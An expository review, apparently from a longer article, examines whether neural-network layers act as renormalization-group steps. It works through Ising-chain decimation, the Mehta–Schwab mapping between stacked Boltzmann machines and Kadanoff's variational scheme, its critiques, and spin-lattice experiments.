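# Network depth as a renormalization scale in deep learning theory

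## What a renormalization step does and what a network layer does

The renormalization group (RG) is a method from theoretical physics for finding how the description of a system changes as one averages away its fine detail. Physicists use it on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, on fluids near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and on quantum fields. In these systems, processes at many length scales matter at once, from the spacing of the atoms up to the size of the sample. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), introduced the method through such problems.

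A deep neural network also works in steps, passing its input, such as an image, through a stack of layers that each compute a new set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Since 2013, theorists have proposed that these layers act like successive renormalization steps, so that depth in a network corresponds to length scale in physics. The proposal has two versions, which use the same terms but have little else in common. One concerns what a trained network does to its data, and the other concerns how the statistics of an untrained network's random starting state change from layer to layer.

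### Block spins

The usual example of an RG step is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site of a regular lattice carries a spin $s_i$, which is either +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree:

$$H = -J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle} s_i s_j ,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours. A configuration occurs with probability proportional to $\exp(-H)$. Physicists call $H$ the Hamiltonian, or in field theory the action. The number $J$ is a coupling, meaning that it sets the strength of one interaction. It already includes the temperature, so a large $J$ means a cold magnet.

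In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested grouping spins into blocks and describing each block by one "block spin". As *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) retells it, the idea was to map the system onto one at a larger scale, then adjust the couplings to preserve all the large-scale properties. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* describes several rules for defining the block spin, including averaging the block's spins, taking their majority vote, and decimation, which keeps some of the original spins and drops the rest.

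Whichever rule one picks, this part of the step is coarse-graining, which replaces each group of variables with a single variable. The probability of a configuration of block spins is the sum of the probabilities of all the detailed configurations compatible with it. Taking this sum is called marginalizing in statistics and integrating out in physics. The Hamiltonian of the coarser system is minus the logarithm of the resulting probability.

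The second operation is rescaling. If the blocks are $b$ sites wide, the new lattice has a spacing $b$ times larger. Measuring lengths in units of the new spacing makes the coarse lattice look like the old one, so their couplings can be compared. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a step as these same two operations, and counts re-expressing the variables and couplings as part of the second. Together, the operations map old couplings to new ones, which *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) writes as $\mathbf K' = \mathcal R(\mathbf K)$. Applying the map repeatedly produces a path through the space of couplings, called the RG flow.

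### The Ising chain with numbers

In one dimension the whole calculation fits in a few lines, and Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, set it out from three spins. Take $s_1, s_2, s_3$ in a row and sum over the middle one:

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{J s_2 (s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(J(s_1+s_3)\big).$$

This equals $2\cosh 2J$ if the outer spins agree and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling $J'$ between the outer spins, with some constant $A$ in front, would give $Ae^{J'}$ and $Ae^{-J'}$ for the same two cases. Matching them and dividing gives $e^{2J'}=\cosh 2J$, which is the same as

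$$\tanh J' = (\tanh J)^2 .$$

So summing out every second spin of a long chain leaves another Ising chain, with half the spins, twice the spacing and a weaker coupling. Nothing in this is approximate. Starting from $J=1$:

| Steps taken | Spacing | $J$ | Chance that neighbours disagree | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.84 |
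| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The correlation length is the distance over which spins still tend to agree. Singh and Singh show that when the two bonds next to a removed spin have different couplings, the hyperbolic tangents of those couplings multiply to give the hyperbolic tangent of the new coupling. Summing out everything between two spins $r$ sites apart therefore leaves them with a correlation of $(\tanh J)^r$, which decays exponentially with length $\xi=-1/\ln\tanh J$. Each step halves $\xi$ as counted in lattice spacings. In the original units, $\xi$ stays at 3.67 for a chain that starts at $J=1$, because the surviving spins keep their positions and correlations. After $k$ steps the chain is viewed at a resolution of $2^k$ sites, so the step count can be pictured as the logarithm of a length. A chain that starts at $J=5$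 has a correlation length of about 11,000 sites and needs thirteen or fourteen steps before it looks disordered.

A fixed point is a description that a further step leaves unchanged. The chain has two: $J=0$, where the spins are independent, and $J=\infty$, where they all point the same way. Repeated steps take any finite $J$ toward zero, which is why the chain has no phase transition above absolute zero.

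Near a fixed point one can ask which small disturbances grow. Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under repeated steps, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it does neither. Close to $J=0$ the recursion is roughly $J'\approx J^2$, so a weak coupling is irrelevant. Close to $J=\infty$ it is easier to follow the chance $p$ that two neighbours disagree. After a step, neighbours disagree if exactly one of the two old bonds between them was broken, so $p'=2p(1-p)$, and a small $p$ doubles every time. That disturbance is relevant. (Singh and Singh linearize in $J$ itself and get a growth factor of exactly 1 at this fixed point, which makes it look marginal. But $J$ is an awkward variable there: it loses about 0.35 per step out of an infinite amount.)

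An example with all three kinds of coupling comes from Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*. They model images as a random intensity field $\phi$ with the Hamiltonian

$$H=\sum_{i\ge 0} y_i\int \big(\nabla^i\phi\big)^2\,d^2r ,$$

where $\nabla^i\phi$ is the $i$-th derivative of the field, so that the later terms respond to finer detail. Coarse-graining over blocks of $b\times b$ pixels multiplies $y_i$ by $b^{2-2i}$. With $b=2$, each step makes $y_0$ four times larger, leaves $y_1$ alone and divides $y_2$ by four. After five steps $y_2$ is down by a factor of about a thousand. Lin and colleagues count $y_1$ among the relevant couplings, though by the usual definition it is marginal. Either way, someone who only sees the coarse image can forget about $y_2$ and everything after it.

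Unlike the chain, the two-dimensional Ising model has a phase transition, at $J=\tfrac12\ln(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.4407$. The flow runs to the disordered fixed point below that value and to the ordered one above it. At the transition the correlation length is infinite and remains so when divided by $b$, so with a suitable blocking rule the flow settles at a third fixed point, neither ordered nor disordered. Other systems flow to the same fixed point. Efrati and colleagues point out that the two-dimensional Ising model describes a liquid turning into a gas as well as it describes a magnet, given the same dimension and the same symmetry between the two states. Such systems form a universality class. Their microscopic details differ, but these enter only through irrelevant couplings, which die away at large scales.

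RG steps also have no inverse. The chain recursion squares $\tanh J$, which removes its sign, so $J=1$ and $J=-1$ both go to 0.66. When $J$ is negative, neighbouring spins tend to oppose each other, so every second spin tends to agree, as it does when $J$ is positive. Once the spins in between are gone, one can't tell from the remaining spins which sign $J$ had. This is a mild case, since anyone who already knew that $J$ was positive could recover it by taking the square root. Roberts and Yaida (2021) give the general reason in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which is that marginalizing deletes information, so two different joint distributions can end up as the same one. Strictly speaking, the renormalization "group" is a semigroup, a set of operations that one can compose but not in general undo.

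### What physicists ask of a step

A procedure must do more than average to count as an RG step. The sources differ in emphasis, but together they set out the following requirements.

1. The step removes variables. In the chain it removes half of them.
2. The result lies in the same family of descriptions as the input, with only the couplings changed. Otherwise one could not repeat the step, and talk of a coupling "flowing" would have no meaning. Lin and colleagues note a wrinkle here: a finite lattice with fewer spins is a different object from the one it came from, so physicists take the lattice to be infinite, and half of infinity is still infinity.
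3. There is a notion of scale, and of locality. Something (usually length or wavelength) says which variables are fine and which are coarse, and variables interact mainly with those near them, after the step as well as before it.
4. The step preserves large-scale observables that somebody has chosen in advance. Lin and colleagues use the example of predicting whether a person will burn a finger on touching a liquid. The temperature is nearly all one needs for that, and the positions and momenta of the individual particles are noise. For a different question they might not be.

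The Ising chain is unusual in meeting all of these exactly. On a square lattice a spin has four neighbours, and summing it out gives $2\cosh\big(J(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4)\big)$. This takes one value if all four neighbours agree, another if they split three to one and a third if they split evenly. Nearest-neighbour couplings on the new lattice cannot reproduce three independent values on their own, so one also needs couplings between spins further apart and a coupling that involves all four spins together. The next step extends the interactions further.

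Physicists can handle the extra terms in two ways. They can drop them, as *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) does on the assumption that the Hamiltonian keeps its form near a fixed point. Or they can keep them all, which, as Greenspan and colleagues remark, makes the theory exact but highly non-local; if it is then truncated to a local theory, it no longer preserves the observables exactly. In practice, the second, third and fourth requirements trade off against one another.

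Another defect of decimation is that, in two dimensions, repeating it indefinitely never leads to a critical fixed point, according to *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*. The likely reason is that decimation leaves the surviving spins unchanged. At a phase transition, correlations fall off as a power of distance, so neighbours on each successive lattice are less correlated than on the one before, and decimation does not compensate for this loss. Block averaging can, if one rescales the block spins along with the lengths.

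Efrati and colleagues say that nobody can carry out the transformation exactly for most systems, so it would be unfair to reject a comparison with neural networks only because it is approximate. One can fairly ask which observables a layer is supposed to preserve and how large the error is.

### A network layer

The simplest deep network is the multilayer perceptron. It consists of neurons arranged in layers, and each neuron does two things. It forms a weighted sum of the signals coming from the previous layer and adds a constant, the bias. That number is its preactivation, $z$. Then it applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function, and sends the result on. Common choices of $\sigma$ are $\tanh$, which flattens out for large inputs, and the ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Roberts and Yaida write this out neuron by neuron. With $z^{(\ell)}$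 for the list of all preactivations in layer $\ell$, $b$ for the list of biases and $W$ for the table of weights, it comes to

$$z^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell+1)}\,\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big)+b^{(\ell+1)},$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each entry of the list separately.

The first layer does the same with the raw input in place of $\sigma(z)$, and the preactivations of the last layer are the output. The number of layers $L$ is the depth, and the number of neurons in a layer, $n_\ell$ or just $n$, is the width. Even a small network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 91 weights and biases. The equation does not require a layer to be narrower than the one before it.

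Training adjusts the weights and biases until the output fits a set of examples. Starting with every weight at zero fails because all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, and the network would behave as if each layer had a single neuron. Practitioners therefore draw the starting values at random. Roberts and Yaida use Gaussian distributions with mean zero, variance $C_b$ for the biases and variance $C_W/n_{\ell-1}$ for the weights into layer $\ell$. Dividing by the width $n_{\ell-1}$ keeps the sum over the previous layer's neurons from growing with the width. With a thousand neurons in the previous layer and $C_W=1$, a typical weight is about 0.03, and a thousand such contributions of random sign add up to something of order one. With weights of order one, the sum would be about thirty.

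Each draw gives a different network, so the same input produces a different output. The ensemble at initialization is the set of all networks one could draw this way, with their probabilities.

### Random data or random weights

An RG step acts on a probability distribution, so we must specify what is random in a network. There are two obvious candidates.

The distribution of a single neuron's preactivation in the fifth layer can describe variation across inputs or across weights. If one trained network processes ten thousand photographs, the values vary because the photographs differ. If ten thousand freshly initialized networks process the same photograph, the values vary because the weights differ. Both distributions change between the fifth layer and the sixth, but there is no reason to expect them to change in the same way.

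The data-side claim, which concerns the first histogram, is that the layers of a trained network coarse-grain the data, so that early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger and more abstract patterns, much as block spins replace spins. Mehta and Schwab (2014) argue for this claim in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. They work with networks whose neurons are binary random variables, like spins, and construct by hand a network that copies the chain recursion above layer by layer. On this view, the description of the data flows from layer to layer, and training is essential because it fits the layers to the patterns in the examples.

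The weight-side claim, which Roberts and Yaida develop, is about the second histogram. They hold a set of inputs $\mathcal D$ fixed and treat the weights and biases as the random quantities. Each layer's preactivations depend on the earlier layers only through the layer just before, so the joint distribution is a product:

$$p\big(z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(L)}\mid\mathcal D\big)=p\big(z^{(L)}\mid z^{(L-1)}\big)\cdots p\big(z^{(2)}\mid z^{(1)}\big)\,p\big(z^{(1)}\mid\mathcal D\big).$$

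They integrate out $z^{(1)}$, then $z^{(2)}$, and so on until only the output is left. They compare this with a physicist integrating out the short wavelengths of a field before the longer ones. At every stage, the action is minus the logarithm of the remaining distribution, and its couplings change from layer to layer by definite recursions, as $J$ does in the chain. They call this flow of the distribution of preactivations over the ensemble "representation group flow". It does not involve training.

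The shared vocabulary can mislead because "relevant" means different things in the two accounts. In Mehta and Schwab, a relevant feature is a pattern in the data that matters more at larger scales, while in Roberts and Yaida, a relevant coupling is an interaction between neurons that gets stronger with depth. Such a coupling does not determine which parts of an image survive. Evidence for one kind of relevance is also not evidence for the other. The recursions for the preactivations of random networks still hold when the input is white noise, which has no large-scale structure to extract. And a trained network might well average away the fine texture of photographs whatever its initial weights were.

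At one point, Roberts and Yaida don't clearly separate trained networks from untrained ones. They introduce their flow with the familiar description of a network that finds edges in its first layers, then fur, then ears and tails, and finally a cat, and they write that their notion of RG flow "makes the heuristic picture given above concrete". That description and the studies they cite to support it are about trained layers, while the recursions in the same chapter describe randomly initialized weights. They connect the two only in a footnote on the suggestion that even untrained networks may contain primitive edge detectors.

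## The mapping between stacked Boltzmann machines and Kadanoff's variational scheme

Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, made one of the earliest proposals to treat depth as what physicists usually call scale or energy. In his example, the data are images. Each pixel is a lattice site with four neighbours, and its colour is a random variable. Coarse-graining produces a sequence of effective Hamiltonians, one per scale. The Hamiltonian for neighbouring pixels might favour edges, the next might favour certain arrangements of edges, and at the deepest level the remaining variables encode only what the picture shows.

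Bény's model runs in the opposite direction, from coarse to fine. He started from the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), a numerical method for quantum systems, and replaced its quantum correlations with classical ones. The model begins with a few variables on the coarsest lattice. Each layer applies a random map that turns every site into a block of sites on a finer lattice. A site may influence only its own block and the sites close to it, so each layer can create correlations at only one length scale, which makes depth a scale by design. If the blocks are two pixels wide, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes ten layers.

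Bény also explained where the analogy with images fails. Physicists usually assume a local Hamiltonian, from which the long-range behaviour follows, but the distribution of natural images probably doesn't come from one. He therefore proposed training the layers one after another, starting with the shortest distances. Training the second layer requires coarse-grained versions of the training images, which one can get only by inverting the first layer. Bény called this the difficult step. He reported no experiments.

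Mehta and Schwab's paper of the following year attracted more attention, and Carrasquilla (2020), in *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter*, calls it "very influential". Whereas Bény had designed a new network around the RG, Mehta and Schwab argued that an architecture already in use amounted to an RG procedure, the variational scheme that Kadanoff, Houghton and Yalabik published in 1976.

### Kadanoff's operator

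Take $N$ spins $v$ with Hamiltonian $H(v)$, and introduce $M<N$ new spins $h$. A function $T_\lambda(v,h)$, with adjustable parameters $\lambda$, couples the new spins to the old ones. Summing over the old spins leaves a Hamiltonian for the new ones:

$$e^{-H^{RG}(h)}=\mathrm{Tr}_v\, e^{T_\lambda(v,h)-H(v)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}_v$ means the sum over all configurations of $v$. The operator $T$ should also satisfy the trace condition,

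$$\mathrm{Tr}_h\, e^{T_\lambda(v,h)}=1\quad\text{for every } v .$$

With this condition, $e^{T}$ is the probability of $h$ given $v$. One draws a configuration of the magnet, chooses the new spins by a rule that may be random, and discards the old spins. Decimation is the special case in which $e^{T}$ is 1 if the new spins copy the surviving old ones and 0 otherwise. A softer rule makes each new spin tend to match the majority of its block, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly.

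Summing the first equation over $h$ and using the trace condition shows that the new system has the same partition function as the old one, $Z=\mathrm{Tr}_v\,e^{-H(v)}$, and therefore the same free energy, $F=-\ln Z$. This matters because physicists obtain measurable quantities from the derivatives of $F$. The magnetization, for example, is the derivative of $F$ with respect to the magnetic field, up to a sign.

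Kadanoff's scheme is variational because nobody can compute the sum over $v$ exactly on a large square lattice. Efrati and colleagues describe an approximation they call potential moving, which shifts interaction terms between squares of the lattice until the old spins sit in small groups, each coupled to new spins but to no old spins outside the group. The sum then splits into many small ones. The shifts average to zero, and because the exponential function is convex, they can only raise $Z$. The computed free energy is therefore a lower bound on the true one, with an error that grows with the variance of the shifted terms. One chooses $\lambda$ to make the bound as high as possible.

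In Mehta and Schwab's account, one picks $\lambda$ to minimize the difference $\Delta F=F^h-F^v$ between the free energies of the new and old spins, and the trace condition is an ideal that one generally can't reach. Chung and Kao (2020), in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group*, object that in Kadanoff's scheme the trace condition holds for every $\lambda$, and only the bound on the free energy depends on $\lambda$. A soft majority rule does satisfy the condition automatically, because its probabilities are normalized. With such a rule, $\Delta F$ would be zero for every $\lambda$ if one could do the sum exactly, so minimizing it couldn't determine $\lambda$.

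### The Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probabilistic model with two layers of binary units, in which visible units interact only with hidden units and hidden units only with visible ones. The visible units $v$ hold the data, for instance black and white pixels. The energy is

$$E(v,h)=-\sum_j b_jh_j-\sum_{ij}v_iw_{ij}h_j-\sum_i c_iv_i ,$$

and a joint configuration has probability $p(v,h)=e^{-E(v,h)}/\mathcal Z$. (Mehta and Schwab write the energy with plus signs, which only reverses the meaning of a positive weight.) Summing $p(v,h)$ over $h$ gives the machine's distribution for the visible units. Minus its logarithm, up to a constant, is a Hamiltonian $H^{RBM}(v)$. Summing over $v$ gives $H^{RBM}(h)$ for the hidden units in the same way.

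Training adjusts the weights $w$ and biases $b,c$ so that the visible distribution comes close to the distribution $P(v)$ of the data. The measure of closeness is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{p(v)} ,$$

which is zero only if the two agree everywhere. In practice one lowers $D$ by an approximate method, contrastive divergence, which estimates the gradient from short random simulations that start at the data.

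In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to build a deep network by stacking RBMs. They trained the first RBM on the data, the second on the responses of the first RBM's hidden units, and so on. Researchers have long since turned to networks whose layers they train together, but stacked RBMs suit a comparison with the RG because every layer has an explicit probability distribution, and hence a Hamiltonian.

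Mehta and Schwab connect the two schemes by setting

$$T(v,h)=-E(v,h)+H(v),$$

where $H(v)=-\ln P(v)$ up to a constant is the Hamiltonian of the data. Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula gives

$$e^{-H^{RG}(h)}=\mathrm{Tr}_v\,e^{-E(v,h)+H(v)-H(v)}=\mathrm{Tr}_v\,e^{-E(v,h)}=e^{-H^{RBM}(h)} .$$

The renormalized Hamiltonian and the Hamiltonian of the RBM's hidden units are the same function. This is the exact mapping of the paper's title.

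### How much the identity contains

$H(v)$ enters the calculation once with each sign and cancels, so the result does not depend on the data at all. It holds for a trained machine, for one with random weights and for one whose weights are all zero. Mehta and Schwab themselves point out that the argument doesn't use the form of $E$ and therefore covers any Boltzmann machine, including machines with connections inside a layer. Nor does it require fewer hidden units than visible ones. Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, complain that the mapping leaves out training. (Their own replacement is no better, since it assumes that the optimal weights are zero, and a network with zero weights ignores its input.)

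The trace condition is more demanding. From the definition of $T$,

$$\mathrm{Tr}_h\,e^{T(v,h)}=e^{H(v)-H^{RBM}(v)} .$$

This equals 1 for every $v$ only if the machine's visible Hamiltonian is the Hamiltonian of the data. An exact RG transformation, in Mehta and Schwab's sense, is thus a machine that fits its data perfectly. They note this themselves, and add that $e^T$ is then the machine's conditional probability of $h$ given $v$. A real machine fits only approximately, so it misses the trace condition by its fitting error. Writing down $T$ also requires knowing $H(v)$. A physicist studying a magnet knows it from the start, but for photographs it is unknown, and the machine is trained to estimate it.

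Training and the variational scheme aim at different quantities. Writing out the definitions gives

$$D=-\big\langle \ln \mathrm{Tr}_h\,e^{T}\big\rangle_P-\Delta F ,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the data. The free-energy difference $\Delta F$ compares two single numbers, and adding a suitable constant to $E$ makes it zero for any machine, however badly it fits. The relative entropy $D$ depends on the probability of every visible configuration. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the two fields use distinct approximation schemes here. Chung and Kao go further and say that the two uses of the word "variational" operate at completely different levels. They also note that a perfect fit guarantees the trace condition only up to a constant factor, which seems harmless, since a constant in the energy absorbs it.

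Two visible spins are enough to show this. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the Hamiltonian $-Jv_1v_2$ with $J=1$, and connect one hidden spin to both with weight $w$. Summing over the hidden spin gives $2\cosh 2w$ if the visible spins agree and 2 if they don't. The same sum decimates the Ising chain, except that here it runs over a hidden spin. The machine fits perfectly when $\cosh 2w=e^{2J}$, or $w\approx1.34$. At that weight $\mathrm{Tr}_h\,e^T$ is 5.44 for all four visible configurations. At $w=1$ it is 2.77 when the spins agree and 5.44 when they disagree, so the condition fails even up to a constant factor. In the well-fitted machine, the hidden spin matches two agreeing visible spins 99.5% of the time and takes either value with equal probability when they disagree, so it acts as a block spin with a slightly noisy majority rule.

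### Three machines for one chain

In a longer chain, the trace condition can hold, apart from the constant, without any coarse-graining. An RBM with one such hidden spin between every pair of neighbours, and all weights equal to 1.34, exactly reproduces the distribution of an Ising chain with $J=1$. Each visible spin also sits between two hidden spins, with the same weights, so summing out the visible spins leaves a hidden chain whose coupling is again 1. The hidden layer therefore has as many spins as the visible one and the same correlation length.

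Mehta and Schwab do require fewer new spins than old ones when they describe Kadanoff's scheme, which would exclude this machine. But that requirement concerns layer sizes, which the network's designer chooses. It doesn't follow from the mapping or from a good fit, and they mention that hidden layers larger than the visible layer are common in practice.

Their one-dimensional example, a hand-built network that copies the chain recursion, has the opposite defect. Half the visible spins connect to the hidden spins, forming a zigzag chain with coupling $J$. Summing out these visible spins decimates the chain and leaves the hidden spins with coupling $J'$. The next layer repeats the construction with weights $J'$, and so on.

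Mehta and Schwab admit that their network contains no information about the other half of the visible spins, which is an important shortcoming. In the machine's distribution those spins are independent and equally likely to point up or down, whereas in the real chain at $J=1$ each of them agrees with a given neighbour 88% of the time. The table shows how much this matters by comparing their network with the one that has a hidden spin on every bond and with a machine that has no connections, all for a long chain with $J=1$.

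| Machine | Hidden units per visible spin | Weight | Relative entropy per visible spin (0 is a perfect fit) | Coupling in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab's construction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| One hidden unit per bond | 1 | 1.34 | 0 | 1 |
| No connections | any number | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

All three satisfy $H^{RG}=H^{RBM}$. The hand-built network has the correct renormalized coupling, but it models the data only somewhat better than a machine that treats the spins as independent, and it is far from exact by the paper's own criterion. The machine with a unit on every bond is exact but leaves the description unchanged. Whether a hidden layer coarse-grains is therefore separate from whether the machine fits its data, and the mapping doesn't connect the two.

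### The counterexample and the reply

The first published criticism took a different line. In August 2016 Henry Lin and Max Tegmark posted the original version of the paper that Lin and colleagues later expanded, with an appendix arguing that a transformation can preserve the free energy and still get the distribution of the data wrong. They took a joint energy of the form

$$E(v,h)=H(v)+H(h)+K(v)+\ln\tilde Z,\qquad \tilde Z=\mathrm{Tr}_v\,e^{-H(v)-K(v)} ,$$

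where $K$ is any function that isn't constant. Summing over both sets of spins gives $\tilde Z\cdot Z/\tilde Z=Z$, so the free energy is exactly right. The visible distribution is proportional to $e^{-H(v)-K(v)}$, which is wrong.

The machine's distribution over its visible spins can be arbitrarily far from the data's, even when the free energies match. For the two spins above, choosing $K=2Jv_1v_2$ reverses the sign of the coupling. The spins in the original magnet disagree 12% of the time, while the machine's visible spins disagree 88% of the time, yet the free energy is unchanged. Lin and Tegmark extended the construction to Hamiltonians with an adjustable parameter, such as a magnetic field. All derivatives of the free energy with respect to that parameter, which are the quantities physicists measure, can then match as well. They concluded that a Kadanoff scheme can be exact, and so good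 enough for computing physical observables, and yet may achieve no unsupervised learning (learning patterns in data without labels).

Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied within two weeks in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*. They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough, said they had never claimed otherwise, and quoted a 1976 warning by Kadanoff and his coauthors that an accurate free energy does not guarantee accurate derivatives. They wrote that the RG needs the trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In Lin and Tegmark's construction, $\mathrm{Tr}_h\,e^T$ is proportional to $e^{-K(v)}$, which varies with $v$ because $K$ does. The trace is about 0.14 when the two spins agree and 7.4 when they disagree. The 2014 paper had stated that $\Delta F=0$ if and only if the trace condition holds. Schwab and Mehta call this a typo, since the trace condition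 implies $\Delta F=0$ but the converse is false.

Schwab and Mehta are right on the narrow point that the counterexample does not refute a mapping that includes the trace condition. But "typo" understates the error, because the 2014 paper also explains in words that one chooses the couplings by minimizing the free-energy difference, and that this "ensures" that the coarse-grained system keeps the long-distance information. Lin and Tegmark's example shows that minimizing the difference does not ensure this.

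The defence also makes the mapping exact only for machines that nobody obtains by training on real data, because for an RBM the trace condition amounts to a perfect fit. And the condition still allows useless cases. Setting $K=0$ in the counterexample satisfies the trace condition and gives the correct visible distribution, but the hidden spins are then a second magnet with no connection to the first. The condition ensures that introducing the hidden spins doesn't change the visible distribution, but it doesn't require the hidden spins to retain anything about the visible ones.

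The reply explicitly does not address Lin and Tegmark's other claims, including their broader objection that renormalization makes sense only after somebody has specified which features to keep. Lin and Tegmark did make an exception for MERA, the method from which Bény had started. They wrote that fitting a MERA is an unsupervised learning problem whose solution does give an RG flow, because of the method's special structure, but that a generic variational model has no such interpretation. This distinction seems right, because each of Bény's layers must handle one length scale, while an RBM can use its hidden units in any way that improves the fit.

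### A version that always satisfies the trace condition

Chung and Kao propose to repair the mapping by dropping $H(v)$ from the operator and using the machine's conditional probability directly:

$$e^{T(v,h)}=p(h\mid v)=\frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{\mathrm{Tr}_h\,e^{-E(v,h)}} .$$

The trace condition now holds for all weights, as in Kadanoff's scheme. The renormalized Hamiltonian also describes something different, namely the hidden units' responses to real data, with distribution

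$$p'(h)=\sum_v p(h\mid v)\,P(v) .$$

Mehta and Schwab's $H^{RBM}(h)$ describes the hidden units of a machine that runs freely and generates its own visible configurations. It coincides with Chung and Kao's version if the machine fits the data perfectly, and generally differs otherwise. When people stack RBMs, they train each new machine on the previous machine's hidden-unit responses to real data, so Chung and Kao's version is closer to what a stack does.

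It also gives a more sensible result for the hand-built chain. Each hidden spin in that network has the same position as an unconnected visible spin, between the same two neighbours, and the same probabilities given their values. Feeding real chain configurations into the visible layer therefore produces hidden spins with exactly the statistics of a decimated chain, including the coupling of 0.66. The network performs an exact coarse-graining step, even though it is a poor model of its data.

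The drawback of this repair is that training no longer has a special status. Any weights, including random ones, define a valid transformation, and Chung and Kao say the choice among them is arbitrary from the point of view of the RG. They choose the weights by minimizing the same relative entropy as before, a criterion they call entirely machine-learning-theoretical. Measurements are then needed to determine whether it produces good RG transformations.

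### The two-dimensional experiment

In their second example, Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of RBMs on configurations of the two-dimensional Ising model, which they simulated on a 40 by 40 lattice with opposite edges joined and a coupling of $J=0.408$. The layers had 1600, 400, 100 and 25 units, with the first layer representing the lattice's spins. They trained each RBM for 200 passes through the data by contrastive divergence, with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and drives many weights to zero. Any hidden unit could connect to any spin in the layer below, and the architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours.

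The paper contains some careless errors. The main text gives the number of configurations as 20,000, but the appendix gives 40,000. The paper also puts the phase transition at a coupling of 0.4352, when the exact value is about 0.4407. Neither error affects the result much, since a coupling of 0.408 is on the disordered side of both values, about 7% below the true transition instead of 6%.

To see what the units had learned, Mehta and Schwab computed an effective receptive field for each one, a map of how strongly it connects to each site of the original lattice. For the first hidden layer this is the weight matrix, $r^{(1)}=W^{(1)}$. For higher layers they multiplied the weight matrices together, $r^{(\ell)}=r^{(\ell-1)}W^{(\ell)}$. The units connected to compact patches of the lattice, which were roughly equal in size within a layer and larger in each successive layer. The 25 top units,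 a 64-fold compression, were enough to reconstruct the large-scale features of individual configurations, at least as judged by eye. Mehta and Schwab concluded that the network was organizing itself to implement block-spin renormalization.

Some of this comes from the design. Mehta and Schwab fixed the number of units in advance, cutting it to a quarter at each layer, as 2 by 2 blocking would. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty to rule out all-to-all couplings between layers so, as expected, each unit connects to only a few others. The receptive fields grow with depth almost automatically, because multiplying the weight matrices adds up the fields of all the lower units that a higher unit connects to, and a sum of several different patches normally covers more of the lattice than one of them does.

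The positions of the connections, however, had to come from the data, because the penalty favours few connections regardless of which ones. A unit with a limited number of connections reduces the relative entropy most by linking strongly correlated spins, which in an Ising magnet are neighbours. The network therefore did learn the geometry of the lattice, but it would presumably do much the same for any data in which nearby variables are the most correlated, whether or not the RG is useful for describing them. Mehta and Schwab did not report the obvious controls: a run without the penalty, a run with hidden layers as large as the visible one, and runs at couplings far from the transition.

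Chung and Kao later trained RBMs on Ising configurations at the transition. They mention no L1 penalty, yet the weights still gathered around a centre and fell off exponentially with distance. Their hidden units all shared one filter of limited size, up to 8 by 8 sites in the published pictures, so their network had some geometry from the start. Even so, the penalty seems to sharpen the blocks without being their only cause.

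The reconstructions are weaker evidence for renormalization than they may appear. An RG step does not need to recover individual configurations, and any summary that records the local majority would pass the test. The exact solution of the model gives a correlation length of about 7.5 sites at $J=0.408$. With 25 units for 1600 spins, each top unit covers an area of 8 by 8 sites, about as wide as the regions in which the spins tend to agree.

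The experiment was also far from the conditions under which the mapping is exact. A hidden unit on every bond gives a perfect fit on the square lattice, as it does on the chain, but this requires 3,200 hidden units, and the experiment's first hidden layer had 400.

A more direct test would have been to check whether the responses of the 400, 100 and 25 hidden units to Ising configurations show the correlations and couplings expected from block-spin renormalization. Three block-spin steps would make the lattice spacing eight times larger and reduce the correlation length to about 0.9 of the new spacing. The nearest-neighbour coupling would fall at each step as the system flows toward disorder. Mehta and Schwab published pictures of the receptive fields and the reconstructions, but no estimate of the couplings in any hidden layer.

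## Comparing layers with renormalization steps on spin systems

The Ising model allows a direct test of whether a network's layers act like RG steps, because physicists know its RG flow. Most studies that run this test report the temperature $T=1/J$ instead of the coupling $J$. On the square lattice, the phase transition is at $T_c\approx2.269$, and a correct RG step raises the temperature of a system above $T_c$ and lowers it for a system below $T_c$.

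### Correlations between a layer and the lattice

De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, compared one layer with one RG step by finding which spins each hidden unit correlates with. They simulated 30,000 configurations of a 32 by 32 lattice near $T_c$. For the RG steps, they twice replaced each 2 by 2 block of spins with its average. They also trained a stack of two RBMs with layers of 1024, 256 and 64 units, and a single RBM that went directly from 1024 units to 64.

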